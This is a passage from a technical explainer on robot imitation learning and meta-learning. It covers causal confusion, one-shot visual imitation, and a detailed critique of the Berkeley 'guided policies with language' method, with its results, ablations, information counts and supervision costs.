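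A variant that takes less human effort asks the person to take control only when the robot gets into trouble. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, the training method for π*0.6, which learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions together. On the hardest of its tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. Interventions are only part of the method, which also learns to estimate how much better than expected each action turned out. Somebody who can do the task still has to watch the robot and be ready to take over, which is a milder form of DAgger's requirement.

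### What the demonstrator was responding to

A recording shows what the demonstrator did but not why. If a person picks up a pan by its handle and puts it on the left burner, it's unclear whether the handle mattered or whether any free burner would have worked. Huang and colleagues point out that a robot can put an object in exactly the right place and still violate a requirement to hold it by the handle. Several varied demonstrations can narrow down what the demonstrator intended, but they take more time. A short sentence could specify the intent directly if the policy can interpret it.

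Demonstrations can also leave it ambiguous what caused the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on camera images that include the dashboard can copy the driver almost perfectly by braking when the light is on. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard masked has to find another cue, such as the pedestrian in front of the car, and drives well.

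de Haan and colleagues reproduced this effect in five simulated tasks: a car that has to rock its way out of a valley (MountainCar), a hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained two policies per task on the same demonstrations. One also received the expert's previous action as an input, which is a convenient clue because experts often continue what they were doing. Both predicted the expert's actions on held-back demonstrations almost without error. When the policies had to act for themselves, the one with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong it had the better score on the held-back demonstrations and still played worse.

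They also reproduce results from an earlier driving study by other researchers, which used a nearly photorealistic video game to compare a policy that could see where the car had recently been with one that couldn't. The policy with the history was better at predicting driving data held back from training, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But it drove much worse, covering a distance of 145 against 269 and needing 2.94 interventions against 1.30. It also had 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though the collision counts vary so much that this difference is uncertain.

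*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues deliberately added the misleading input to the five simulated tasks. But it also describes copying the previous action as a widespread problem for policies that see several past observations. This makes it harder to give robots the memory they often need to know which steps of a task they have finished. Copying also makes a low ε on recorded demonstrations weak evidence that a policy has learned the task.

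To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then tested which subset gives the best behaviour. In one version, the policy acts with different subsets, and the total reward of each attempt shows which inputs to ignore. This version found the true causes on MountainCar and the hopping robot within tens of attempts. In the other version, an expert labels the states on which the subsets disagree most. This also worked on both tasks with few labels, whereas DAgger needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the hopping robot to reach similar scores, but it didn't help on the Atari games. The reward-based version worked on all the tasks, but it needs a score for each attempt, which brings back part of the reward function that demonstrations were meant to replace.

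### One demonstration per new task

Meta-learning can reduce the number of demonstrations each new task needs. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, applied MAML to demonstrations. Each meta-training task has at least two demonstrations, A and B, with the objects in different places. MAML's inner step adjusts the weights to copy the demonstrator's actions in A, and its outer loop measures how closely the adjusted policy matches the actions in B. A policy that memorises the positions in A will do badly on B. Meta-training therefore favours weights that carry over what the two demonstrations share, such as the target object, and ignore what differs. This resolves some of the ambiguity of a single demonstration, but only for the kinds of variation that the training tasks contain.

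The researchers tested the method on a real PR2 robot arm, which had to put an item it was holding into one of three containers. For meta-training, people teleoperated the robot through 1,293 demonstrations with about 100 objects. The robot then received one demonstration with objects it had never seen, and had to repeat the task with the containers moved. It succeeded in 90% of trials. A recurrent network that took the demonstration as input and a policy that received only an image of the final scene each succeeded in 25%. The recurrent approach came from *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017), which had used far more training data, so the small dataset put it at a disadvantage. The researchers had programmed the gripper to open at the end, so the robot did not learn to release the item.

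A simulated pushing experiment by Finn and colleagues gives some of the best evidence for using demonstrations to specify tasks. The objects varied in shape, friction and mass, and the robot had to push an unfamiliar one to a target after a single demonstration. It succeeded 86% of the time with the full recording, 73% without the demonstrator's actions, and 66% with video alone. A policy that saw only the final image succeeded about 57% of the time. Finn and colleagues suggest that it did worse because the full movement contains information about the object's friction and mass. That policy also had a different design, which may explain part of the gap, but the other three results came from the same method. A demonstration can easily record how hard to push and when to ease off, which are hard to describe in words. An instruction such as "push it gently" leaves most of this to the policy's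 earlier training.

The method saves effort only on the new task. The pushing experiment used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert for each meta-training task, so someone still had to specify rewards. The test tasks differed from the training tasks mainly in their objects. The method also doesn't address compounding errors.

Developers of today's large models similarly do heavy training first, then use a small amount of data, usually hours, for each new task. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 reached an average success rate of 75% on four difficult tasks with less than 10 hours of data per task, compared with 40% for π0.5, a successor of π0. Generalist AI claims a 99% success rate for *GEN-1* on simpler tasks with one hour of robot data for each, but this has not been independently confirmed. Some general models can instead take a demonstration as part of their input, with no further training.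 Someone still has to perform each new task successfully at least once, in a form that the robot can use.

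## The 2018 Berkeley method for learning from language corrections

A person who can't perform a task with a robot's arm can often watch an attempt and say what was wrong with it. Co-Reyes and colleagues built their method, "guided policies with language" (GPL), around this ability. They posted it in 2018 and presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019.

### Why one instruction may not be enough

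Co-Reyes and colleagues point out that describing an exact spot on a table in words is awkward, and that telling the robot which way to move the object is easier. They also argue that a policy may be unable to work out how to carry out even a perfectly precise instruction. For example, the exact coordinates of a spot don't help a policy that hasn't learned which pushes bring a block to that spot.

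Corrections can help in both cases. "Move a little left" adds information about the target, while "Touch the red block" specifies a first step. Co-Reyes and colleagues also expect corrections to get a policy out of local optima, where every small change makes the behaviour worse even though a very different behaviour would be better.

The Berkeley researchers built two simulated environments in which the instruction is deliberately insufficient. Their poster says one tests underspecified instructions, where the agent can't see where things are, and the other tests ambiguous instructions, where the person describes the goal imprecisely.

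### Six rooms with closed doors

In the first environment, an agent moves around a grid representing a building's floor plan. It has to fetch an object from one of six rooms and carry it to a coloured square in another. Each room has a door of a different colour, which the agent must open to see inside. The agent can see only the 7 × 7 cells around it, and walls block its view. An attempt lasts 100 steps. At each step, the agent can move in one of four directions, pick something up or drop it. An instruction such as "Move green triangle to green square" names the object and the destination but not the rooms they are in.

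Each task combines one of 6 object colours, one of 3 shapes, one of 6 colours for the square, and two different rooms out of 6. Co-Reyes and colleagues report the resulting total of 6 × 3 × 6 × (6 × 5) = 3,240 tasks. There are only 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 instructions, so each one fits 30 different choices of rooms. Positions are random and there are decoy objects and squares, so the agent can't learn where green triangles usually are and has to search or wait for a correction.

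A program writes the corrections. It has a list of five subgoals for each task, which for the green triangle might be:

1. Enter the blue room.
2. Pick up the green triangle.
3. Exit the blue room.
4. Enter the purple room.
5. Go to the green goal.

After each attempt, the program finds the first subgoal that the agent failed to complete and gives it as the correction. A human could do the same only if they knew where the triangle was.

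This rule can produce 36 sentences: 6 for entering a room, 18 for picking up an object, 6 for leaving a room and 6 for going to a goal. A choice among 36 sentences carries at most log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, far less than the 230 bits per intervention that Co-Reyes and colleagues report for language feedback in their slides. Still, 5.2 bits is much more than a yes or no provides, and two corrections that name the right rooms are enough to identify one of the 30 possibilities.

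### A gripper among obstacles

The second environment is a block-pushing task in the MuJoCo physics simulator. A gripper has to push one of three movable blocks to a target, with five fixed blocks in the way. The state consists of 19 numbers, three for the gripper's position and orientation and sixteen for the coordinates of the eight blocks. It doesn't include the target's position, so the policy can get that information only from language. The instruction names the block to push and an obstacle near the target.

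The program that writes corrections for this task does have the target's coordinates. It chooses at random among three kinds of correction:

- a direction with a rough distance, such as "Move a lot down right"
- a position relative to an obstacle, such as "Move left of the white block"
- the block to push, such as "Touch the red block"

The sentences in both environments follow fixed patterns. The project's software release, *Code for running "Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning"*, generates the tasks with a context-free grammar, a set of rules that fill slots such as colour and shape. Co-Reyes and colleagues call the result "fake language". The fixed wording makes learning easier because the policy never has to handle two people describing the same mistake in different words.

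A correction should make the next attempt better, but neither program checks whether it does. *Generating Language Corrections for Teaching Physical Control Tasks* (2023) later made this effect the definition of a good correction. Write d for the discrepancy between a student's trajectory and an expert's. The best correction u is the one that minimises

d(student's next attempt after hearing u, expert's attempt) − d(student's last attempt, expert's attempt).

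Under this definition, the same sentence can be good for one student and useless for another. GPL's rule for the rooms does not depend on the student's abilities. It produces "Enter the green room" after every attempt that fails to reach that room, even if the policy has never learned to connect those words with the green door.

### What the policy receives

A task T comes with an instruction L, and attempt i produces a trajectory τᵢ and a correction cᵢ ~ F_T(τᵢ). F_T stands for whoever or whatever gives the corrections, and its result can vary, since two people might comment on the same attempt differently. After i attempts, the policy chooses its actions according to

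π(a | s, L, τ₁, …, τᵢ, c₁, …, cᵢ).

The policy has the current state, the instruction and a record of all earlier attempts with their corrections, which is empty before the first attempt. Each attempt restarts the task, so the agent must repeat the steps it got right and fix the one it got wrong. A correction such as "Enter the red room" covers only the next step, so the policy also needs the earlier corrections to reach that step.

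### Three modules and an average

The network has to turn sentences and trajectories of different lengths into *embeddings*, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. Co-Reyes and colleagues divided this work among three modules.

The instruction module represents each word as 16 learned numbers. A one-dimensional convolutional network (CNN) then applies the same small filters to every pair of neighbouring words, and further layers reduce the result to a single embedding, z_im, with 32 numbers in the rooms environment and 16 in the pushing environment.

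The correction module processes each earlier attempt together with its correction. It reads the correction much as the instruction module reads the instruction, using the same word embeddings. From the trajectory it keeps every 25th state in the rooms and every 70th in the pushing task, so a 350-step push is reduced to about five states. Another CNN turns these states into an embedding of the trajectory. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of fully connected layers, then combines the two embeddings into 32 numbers. Because the correction is combined with the trajectory, "Move a little left" can mean something different for a block that stopped near the pink obstacle than for one that stopped near the white obstacle.

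The module then averages over the n pairs in the record:

z_cm = (1/n) Σⱼ MLP( CNN(τⱼ), CNN(cⱼ) ).

(The published formula sums from j = 0 to n, which is n + 1 terms including the empty pair at the start, but the accompanying text describes an average.)

The policy module takes z_im, z_cm and the current state, and gives each possible action a probability. In the pushing task, its input of 16 + 32 + 19 = 67 numbers passes through three layers of 256 units. In the rooms task, another CNN first compresses the agent's view of the grid. The averaging keeps the input the same size, so the same network can handle any number of corrections.

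### What the average loses

An average is the same whatever order its terms come in. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, studied functions of this kind. They proved, for inputs from a countable collection, that a function ignores the order of its inputs exactly when it has the form

f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) ), summing over the x in X.

Here φ transforms each input separately, and ρ processes the sum of the results. GPL fits this form for any given number of corrections. Each x is an attempt with its correction, φ is the network that embeds the pair, and ρ includes the division by n and the policy module. Training therefore cannot make the policy respond to the order itself of the corrections.

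Order doesn't matter for some kinds of evidence. In *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) describe a later Berkeley method that adapts from rewards. They deliberately ignored the order of its evidence, which consists of transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. They argue that when the state is fully observed, a collection of transitions is enough to identify the task, regardless of their order.

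A correction depends more on its context. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (2023), which applies theories of conversation to teaching an agent, treats a correction as a remark that rejects some aspect of the agent's latest action. GPL preserves part of this context by joining each correction to the attempt it corrects before averaging. But it has no direct way to represent a correction that refers to an earlier one, such as "Not that far" or "No, the other way".

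The problem is clearest when the person changes their mind. Suppose the agent makes the same attempt τ twice, and the person says "Move a little left" after the first and "Move a little right" after the second. The record contains (τ, left) and (τ, right). If the person had given these corrections in the opposite order, they would now want the block to go left, but the average and the policy's behaviour would be the same. The latest correction also gets no extra weight, so after five corrections it makes up only about a fifth of the average.

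Comparing attempts is also difficult because the correction module embeds each pair without access to the others. If "Move a lot up" led to an overshoot, the policy module has to detect this from whatever information remains in the 32 averaged numbers. The review *Set-to-Sequence Methods in Machine Learning* (2021) warns that adding up embeddings generally prevents a model from learning interactions between the elements.

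The simulated corrections avoid the worst of this problem. They are more consistent than a human teacher's would be, because the programs that generate them never reverse or refer to earlier corrections. "Enter the green room" remains good advice for the whole task, and "Move a little left" remains true of the attempt it was given for.

### Meta-training, step by step

The expert for each training task, π*_T(a | s), is trained by reinforcement learning on that task's reward function. In the room tasks, Co-Reyes and colleagues set the reward at each step to −0.01 times the distance to the next subgoal, plus a bonus of 100 the first time the agent completed each subgoal. An expert needs no instruction because it learns only one task, including the route to the right room.

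The GPL policy then learns from these experts through a version of DAgger, the method in which an expert labels the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Start with an empty dataset D.
2. Take a training task T with its instruction L, and start an empty record of attempts and corrections.
3. Run the current policy on the task, with L and the record as inputs, and save the new trajectory.
4. For every state s in that trajectory, get the action a* that the task's expert would take there.
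5. Add each state to D, together with a*, L and the record as it stood during the attempt.
6. Generate a correction for the new trajectory, and add both to the record.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the agent solves the task or reaches the maximum number of corrections.
8. After doing this for every training task, train the policy on the whole of D, then return to step 2 with the retrained policy.

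In steps 5 and 6, the correction to attempt 1 first becomes an input with the states of attempt 2, because the agent hadn't received it during attempt 1. The policy therefore learns to predict the expert's actions using the correction. Step 8 is behaviour cloning with L and the record as extra inputs, so the loss for each example is again −log of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. The network makes five passes through the data before each new round of attempts.

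The network learns to recognize objects and understand words because this helps it predict what the experts do, without being given object labels or word definitions. Suppose the agent stands between two doors, and the expert goes left in half of the training tasks and right in the other half. If the instruction doesn't indicate which door to take, the policy can do no better than assign each direction a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of −log 0.5, or about 0.69, per example. Once the record includes "Enter the green room" and the green door is on the left, the policy can bring this loss close to zero, but only by learning which door the words refer to.

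The policy also has to train on its own failed attempts. An expert's attempts contain nothing to correct, so training on those alone wouldn't teach the policy what corrections mean. Its mistakes also change as it improves. An early policy may wander around without entering any room, while a later one may pick up the right object and take it to the wrong place. The researchers collected new attempts in every round so that the corrections in the dataset would match the current policy's mistakes.

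A drawback of copying experts is that the GPL policy isn't rewarded for gathering information. Each expert has trained on a single layout and can head straight for the object, so it has no reason to open a door just to look inside, and the policy learns to copy these direct routes. In RL², by contrast, exploring on the first attempt can be rewarded. GPL therefore depends on the person for information that an agent might have found by searching.

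### A new task: the purple ball

On a new task, only steps 3 and 6 remain. The agent receives no reward or expert labels for the states, and the policy's weights don't change. Everything the policy has learned about the task is in the record, so clearing the record would erase it.

New tasks in the pushing environment have new target locations. In the rooms, a test task combines five subgoals in a way that never occurred in meta-training, although each subgoal is familiar. Co-Reyes and colleagues illustrate the process with a task in which the agent has to take a purple ball from the green room to a goal in the red room. The number of subgoals completed at each attempt can be worked out from the rule for choosing corrections.

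| Attempt | Corrections so far | What the agent does | Subgoals completed | Next correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Goes through the grey door | 0 of 5 | Enter the green room |
| 2 | Green room | Picks up the ball in the green room, then enters the blue room | 3 of 5 | Enter the red room |
| 3 | Green room, red room | Takes the ball to the goal | 5 of 5 | None |

On the first attempt, the policy has only the instruction, which doesn't mention any rooms. A random choice of room would be right one time in six, and the grey room is wrong. The correction program stops at the first item on its list, so it tells the agent to enter the green room and doesn't mention the ball.

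The agent starts again, now with one attempt and one correction in its record. It enters the green room and picks up the ball, even though the correction didn't mention picking anything up. The instruction names the ball, and every training task involved fetching an object, so the policy needed only the location. The agent then leaves with the ball and goes into the blue room. It has completed the first three subgoals, and the next is to enter the red room.

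On the third attempt, the agent has to visit the green room before the red room, but averaging the corrections "Enter the green room" and "Enter the red room" loses their order. The rest of the policy's input can make up for this. The agent's observations include what it is carrying, so the snapshots from the second attempt may show it with the ball, while those from the first can't. The current state also shows whether it has the ball yet. A policy could learn to follow the first correction when the agent is empty-handed and the second when it has the ball. In this example, the agent visits the rooms in the right order and solves the task after two corrections.

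Progress can be less steady. In their slides, Co-Reyes and colleagues show an agent that has to move a blue triangle to a green goal and succeeds after four corrections: enter the blue room, enter the red room, exit the blue room, and pick up the blue triangle. By the program's rule, its five attempts completed 0, 3, 2, 1 and 5 of the 5 subgoals. On the second attempt, it carried the triangle out of the blue room. It was then told to enter the red room, but on the third attempt it failed to leave the blue room, and on the fourth it didn't pick up the triangle.

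Another of their examples ends in failure. The agent had fetched a green ball from the purple room, but it left the ball behind after a fourth correction told it to go to the green goal. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest using more varied corrections during training, and giving the agent a different correction when it can't use the first.

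## What the Berkeley method achieved, and the supervision it needed

Co-Reyes and colleagues tested GPL on tasks that they had kept out of meta-training, and they scored each attempt by its *completion rate*. In the rooms, this is the share of the five subgoals that the agent completed. In the pushing task it is

1 − (final distance from block to target) / (initial distance from block to target).

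A block that starts 10 units from the target and ends 2 units away scores 0.8, and one that ends up further away than it started gets a negative score. These are the mean rates that Co-Reyes and colleagues report, averaged over five random seeds:

| Corrections received | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All information at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 0.066 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
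| Pushing | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The last column is for a separate policy that was given, in advance, the full list of subgoals in the rooms, or the block to push and the target's exact coordinates in the pushing task. Another policy, which had only the instruction, scored 0.075 in the rooms and 0.64 in the pushing task, about the same as GPL before any corrections.

The first correction helps most in both environments. In the rooms, the starting score of 0.066 is about what the agent would earn by guessing, if it picked the right room one time in six and then completed two subgoals. After five corrections, it completes 4.1 of the 5 subgoals on average. In the pushing task, the instruction alone gets the block about two thirds of the way because it names an obstacle near the target. One correction reduces the remaining distance from 35% of the original to 20%,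 and five reduce it to 10%. Exact coordinates reduce it to 4%, so they are the better choice when a person can supply them.

Co-Reyes and colleagues' slides report completion rates under the heading "Success Rates on New Tasks", but a completion rate doesn't show how many tasks the agent solved. An agent that averaged 4.1 of the five subgoals could have solved 82% of the tasks and completed no subgoals in the rest, or solved only 10% and completed four subgoals in each of the others. A user would care a great deal about the difference, because the final subgoal is to bring the object to its destination.

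GPL outperformed the policy given the full list after four corrections. Co-Reyes and colleagues describe this as doing better with less information, and suggest that a model can learn what one correction changes more easily than it can learn to act on a long list. That may be right, but a correction is also chosen after an attempt, so it identifies the step the policy has just failed, which the list does not. Giving the other policy the full list and then reminding it of each failed step would separate the two explanations.

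### Learning from mistakes, or following instructions in instalments

GPL is supposed to interpret each correction in light of the attempt it refers to. To find out how much each input contributes, Co-Reyes and colleagues removed them one at a time in the rooms environment:

| Version | 1 correction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| No instruction | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
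| No past trajectories | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Latest correction only | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The small differences in this table mean little. After one correction, the complete model and the version with only the latest correction have the same information, yet they score 0.46 and 0.49. That gap must come from chance or from differences in training, so a gap of 0.03 elsewhere in the table could too. Removing the instruction lowers the score by no more than that. A small loss makes sense because corrections such as "Pick up the green triangle" and "Go to the green goal" eventually repeat the information in the instruction.

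Removing the past trajectories lowers the final score by only 0.05. The model then has the collected sentences but no record of what it did wrong, and its score still rises from 0.44 to 0.77. Most of the improvement in the rooms therefore comes from sentences that someone could have given before the first attempt. The correction program identifies the mistakes, and the policy has to carry out the instructions it has collected so far.

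This is also why earlier corrections matter. When the agent has only the latest one, performance drops from 0.49 to 0.44 after the second correction. An agent that has just received "Enter the red room" but no longer has "Enter the green room" may go straight to the red room without the ball. Co-Reyes and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour, in which agents undid their progress.

The pushing task would be a better test of learning from mistakes, since "Move a little left" can't be understood without knowing where the block ended up, but the ablations cover only the rooms. The rise from 0.65 to 0.90 doesn't show whether the policy learned from its mistakes either, because many of the pushing corrections, such as "Touch the red block" and "Move left of the white block", make sense without the trajectory.

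Giving instructions a bit at a time is still valuable to users, because they don't have to work out in advance which details the robot lacks and can supply them as attempts go wrong. But this only works if the user knows the right correction and can put it into words. Someone who can see that the robot is in the wrong room, but doesn't know which room is right, can help much less.

### How much information a correction carries

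Co-Reyes and colleagues tested this by varying the program's corrections. Some gave only the direction of the next room, such as "goal room is southwest". Others gave only yes-or-no information, such as "you are in the wrong room".

A message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so an unlikely message carries more. Course slides from the University of Liège illustrate this with a submarine hidden on one of 64 squares. A hit on the first shot has a probability of 1/64 and gives log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A miss has a probability of 63/64 and gives only about 0.02 bits, because 63 squares remain. The same calculation applies to an object in one of six equally likely rooms:

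- naming the right room: −log₂(1/6) ≈ 2.58 bits
- ruling out one room: −log₂(5/6) ≈ 0.26 bits

Naming the right room gives about ten times as much information as ruling out one wrong room. The information a direction gives depends on the floor plan. If two of the six rooms lie to the southwest, "southwest" gives log₂(6/2) ≈ 1.58 bits.

| Type of correction | Information about the room | Completion after 1 | Completion after 5 |
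|---|---|---|---|
| Next subgoal | 2.58 bits, if it names the room | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Direction | 1.58 bits, if two rooms fit | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Yes or no | 0.26 bits for a "no" | 0.07 | 0.09 |

A version that used all the types reached 0.61. The ranking fits the information count, but GPL's yes-or-no score of 0.09 is far lower than the count can explain. If the agent tries a different room each time and hears five times that it was wrong, the object must be in the sixth room. An agent that kept track could enter that room, pick up the object and leave, which would already complete three of the five subgoals, for a score of 0.6.

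Two features probably contribute to this. To use the correction "you are in the wrong room", the policy has to work out from its trajectory which room it was in. But the correction module keeps only every 25th state of a 100-step attempt, and the colour of the door may not be visible in any of them. The experts also know where to go, so they never demonstrate a systematic search for the policy to copy. GPL shows little ability to reason from a correction that only rules something out, although it can follow one that contains the answer.

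Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, give a more general account of why the content of feedback matters. In one of their examples, a learner has to find a hidden sequence of L steps, with S options for each step. They use a measure of difficulty that reflects how many different attempts can still teach the learner something about the reward. It grows with L and S as follows:

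| Feedback after an attempt | Difficulty grows as | With S = 6 and L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | S^L | 36 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 12 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 2 |
| The whole correct sequence | constant | 1 |

The last column applies this to the two unknown rooms. It is only a guide, because the formulas describe rates of growth and the two rooms also have to be different. GPL's program supplies the correct version of the first wrong step, so an ideal learner would need about two corrections. Counting bits gives the same answer. The instruction leaves 30 possible pairs of rooms, or log₂ 30 ≈ 4.91 bits, and the names of the two rooms supply 2.58 + 2.32 bits, which is equal up to rounding.

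GPL scored only 0.65 after two corrections. Some corrections don't name a new room, but missing information can't fully explain the low score, because the policy given the complete list of subgoals scored only 0.73. Xu and colleagues assume a learner that can already check possible answers against the feedback and choose the best action for each, whereas GPL has to learn to do both during meta-training. Its later corrections therefore seem to help it carry out a task that the earlier ones had largely specified.

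### Replacing the sentence with a score

Co-Reyes and colleagues also trained a version of GPL that received the total reward of each attempt instead of a sentence. It did poorly in the rooms but reasonably well in the pushing task. They conclude that sentences carry much more information than rewards do in the rooms, and that rewards or preferences may be a workable alternative to sentences for continuous tasks such as pushing.

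The reward formulas suggest why language had a clearer advantage in the grid world of rooms than in the pushing task, which resembles robot manipulation. In the rooms, the agent gets 100 for each new subgoal and loses 0.01 per step for each unit of distance to the next one. An agent that spends 100 steps about 10 cells from its next subgoal loses only about 10. The score therefore mostly counts completed subgoals, and going to one wrong room scores about the same as going to another. In the pushing task, the score depends throughout the attempt on the distance between block and target. If one attempt moves the block left and another moves it right, comparing their scores shows which direction is better. But a person can't easily supply such a score, since it requires measuring two distances at each of 350 steps.

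Ordinary reinforcement learning can use the same rewards to train a separate policy for each new task. Co-Reyes and colleagues found that it needed more than 1,000 attempts to match GPL's performance after at most five corrected attempts. Pretraining a policy on the other tasks and then adapting it with rewards took fewer attempts than training from scratch, but still more than 1,000. With enough attempts, though, reinforcement learning produced better policies than GPL. Extra corrections narrow the gap only slowly. GPL trained with up to five corrections per task, and giving it ten at test time raised its score from 0.82 to 0.86 in the rooms and from 0.90 to 0.95 in the pushing task. If a robot will repeat one task thousands of times, reinforcement learning could be the better choice because its higher final score may matter more than its slower training.

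### New combinations and two failures

In another test, Co-Reyes and colleagues kept certain objects out of meta-training. The policy might have seen green objects and triangles, for example, but never a green triangle. After five corrections, GPL scored 0.75 on tasks with the unseen objects, compared with 0.82 in the main test. The policy given the full list of subgoals dropped further, from 0.73 to 0.57. GPL can therefore combine a familiar colour with a familiar shape. The test didn't include new colours, shapes or kinds of action, and Co-Reyes and colleagues say the method would have to handle new concepts for real-world use.

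The paper also describes one failure in each environment. In the rooms, the agent left behind the green ball that it had fetched on an earlier attempt. The record still contained the earlier corrections, so keeping corrections doesn't guarantee that the policy will continue to act on them.

The pushing failure has a different cause. The agent pushed the correct block and almost reached the target after two corrections. The next two corrections told it to go near the green block, and its new route put the green block in the way. Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute the failure to the bulky gripper, the angle of approach and a target very close to the obstacle. They think two corrections might have been enough if the target had been slightly further away.

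The corrections in this case correctly placed the target near the green block, but they described where the block should end up, when the policy needed advice about how to get it there. A person watching might have suggested going around the other side, a suggestion the program could not produce.

### The supervision behind five corrections

A new task costs the user an instruction and up to five corrections. Meta-training costs far more. Besides an expert for every training task, each trained on the dense, hand-written reward for its environment, it needs corrections for the policy's own attempts:

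| | Rooms | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 1,700 | 750 |
| Rounds of data collection | 6 | 9 |
| Corrections per task | 30 | 45 |
| Total corrections | 51,000 | 33,750 |
| Human time at an assumed 10 seconds each | about 142 hours | about 94 hours |

The last row is calculated, not measured: 51,000 × 10 = 510,000 seconds, or about 142 hours. Studies of simpler feedback suggest that ten seconds is not excessive. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to choose between two clips of 1 to 2 seconds each. Participants in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 preferences per minute, or roughly 4 seconds per rating and 7 per preference. Someone correcting GPL would have to watch a whole attempt, work out what went wrong and describe the fix in words.

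A few people could do 142 hours of this in a week or two. They couldn't replace the trained experts, though, because GPL's training method needs an expert action for every state the policy visits, and the trained experts can supply these automatically. If all the attempts run to their full length, 51,000 attempts of 100 steps contain 5.1 million states, and 33,750 attempts of 350 steps contain about 11.8 million.

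Training the experts also takes most of the attempts. If reinforcement learning needs N attempts to match GPL on one task, training 1,700 experts with the same algorithm and rewards takes at least 1,700N. GPL saves at most N attempts on each new task, so it would have to learn more than 1,700 new tasks to save any overall. Only 1,540 of the 3,240 tasks in the rooms environment remain outside meta-training. The method can still be useful because simulated attempts are easy to run, but the comparison of five attempts with 1,000 leaves out the attempts used to train the experts.

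### Where the reward engineering went

In their slides, Co-Reyes and colleagues summarise one benefit of the method as "Avoid demos/reward functions using human-in-the-loop". This is true when learning a new task but not during meta-training, where every expert depends on a reward function. They state this in the paper, and present the method as a way to turn policies learned from rewards into a policy that learns quickly from language.

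Moving the rewards still reduces the work. Co-Reyes and colleagues wrote one formula for the rooms and filled in different subgoals for each task, so they didn't have to invent 1,700 reward functions. A developer can also check a formula in simulation before any user depends on it. But one formula is enough only because all the tasks have the same structure. A robot that has to push blocks, fold towels and pour coffee would need a way of scoring each task, with its own measurement and shaping problems.

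The move can also spread the effects of a mistake. A bad reward for a single task makes the robot learn only that task badly, but if the bad reward is part of meta-training, the experts learn flawed behaviour and the policy learns to associate words with it. For example, if the reward favoured hitting blocks over pushing them, the policy would interpret "Move a little left" as a small hit to the left in every later task. A user could keep correcting the result, but only with words that the policy had learned from the same experts.

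The phrase "without rewards" also understates how much the experiments depend on hidden task information. For new tasks, the correction program uses the same list of subgoals or target coordinates that a reward function would use. The policy receives this information only through the program's sentences. A real user would have to rely on their own observation and judgement to give corrections.

*Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2022), a later project that shares three authors with GPL, addresses the demands of training. Its agent also learns to follow advice before it meets the new task, through reinforcement learning with shaped rewards and a scripted coach. But these rewards can be simpler, because they score whether the agent follows the advice. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, for example, the reward measures how closely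 its direction of travel matches the best direction. Only the easiest type of advice has to be taught this way. An agent that understands directions can then be guided through tasks to produce training examples for harder types, such as distant waypoints.

In Watkins and colleagues' simple maze environment, the supervision saved over four new mazes made up for the supervision used in initial training. Including that training, the best form of advice required an eighth as much supervision as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as much as dense rewards. This calculation counts a piece of advice, a demonstrated action and a single reward equally, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. For the four-legged robot, they say it might take many more than three new mazes to make up for the initial training. Reinforcement learning again did better in the long run, reaching near-perfect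 performance in two of that robot's mazes while the coached policy levelled off.

Watkins and colleagues also ran small trials with real people, which the GPL experiments lacked. Berkeley researchers coached the four-legged robot for 30 minutes by clicking on waypoints. The resulting policy did about as well as one trained on rewards with 3,000 more pieces of supervision. This result is suggestive at best, because there were only two runs per condition. Clicking on a screen also avoids the difficulty of understanding what people say.

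Another way to reduce human supervision is to have the computer invent the training tasks. In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues argue that ordinary meta-reinforcement learning "shifts the human burden from algorithm to task design". Their method first learns a range of distinguishable behaviours without rewards from a person, then turns each behaviour into a training task by rewarding states that are typical of it. On several simulated control problems, agents trained this way learned new tasks faster than reinforcement learning from scratch and came close to the performance of meta-learning on hand-designed tasks.

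Gupta and colleagues' method saves the developer effort, but the user still has to supply a reward function for the new task. GPL removes that requirement for the user but takes more work from the developer. Combining the two would require instructions and corrections for tasks the computer invented, and many of those behaviours may have no obvious description in words.

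## Adapting to a new task from one written instruction

Corrections take up the user's time, because someone has to watch every attempt and comment on it. Co-Reyes and colleagues needed them partly because they deliberately left information out of their instructions, and GPL did no better than an ordinary instruction-following policy before the first correction. If the instruction identifies the task, a meta-trained policy might need nothing more from the user.

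### Reading first, then acting

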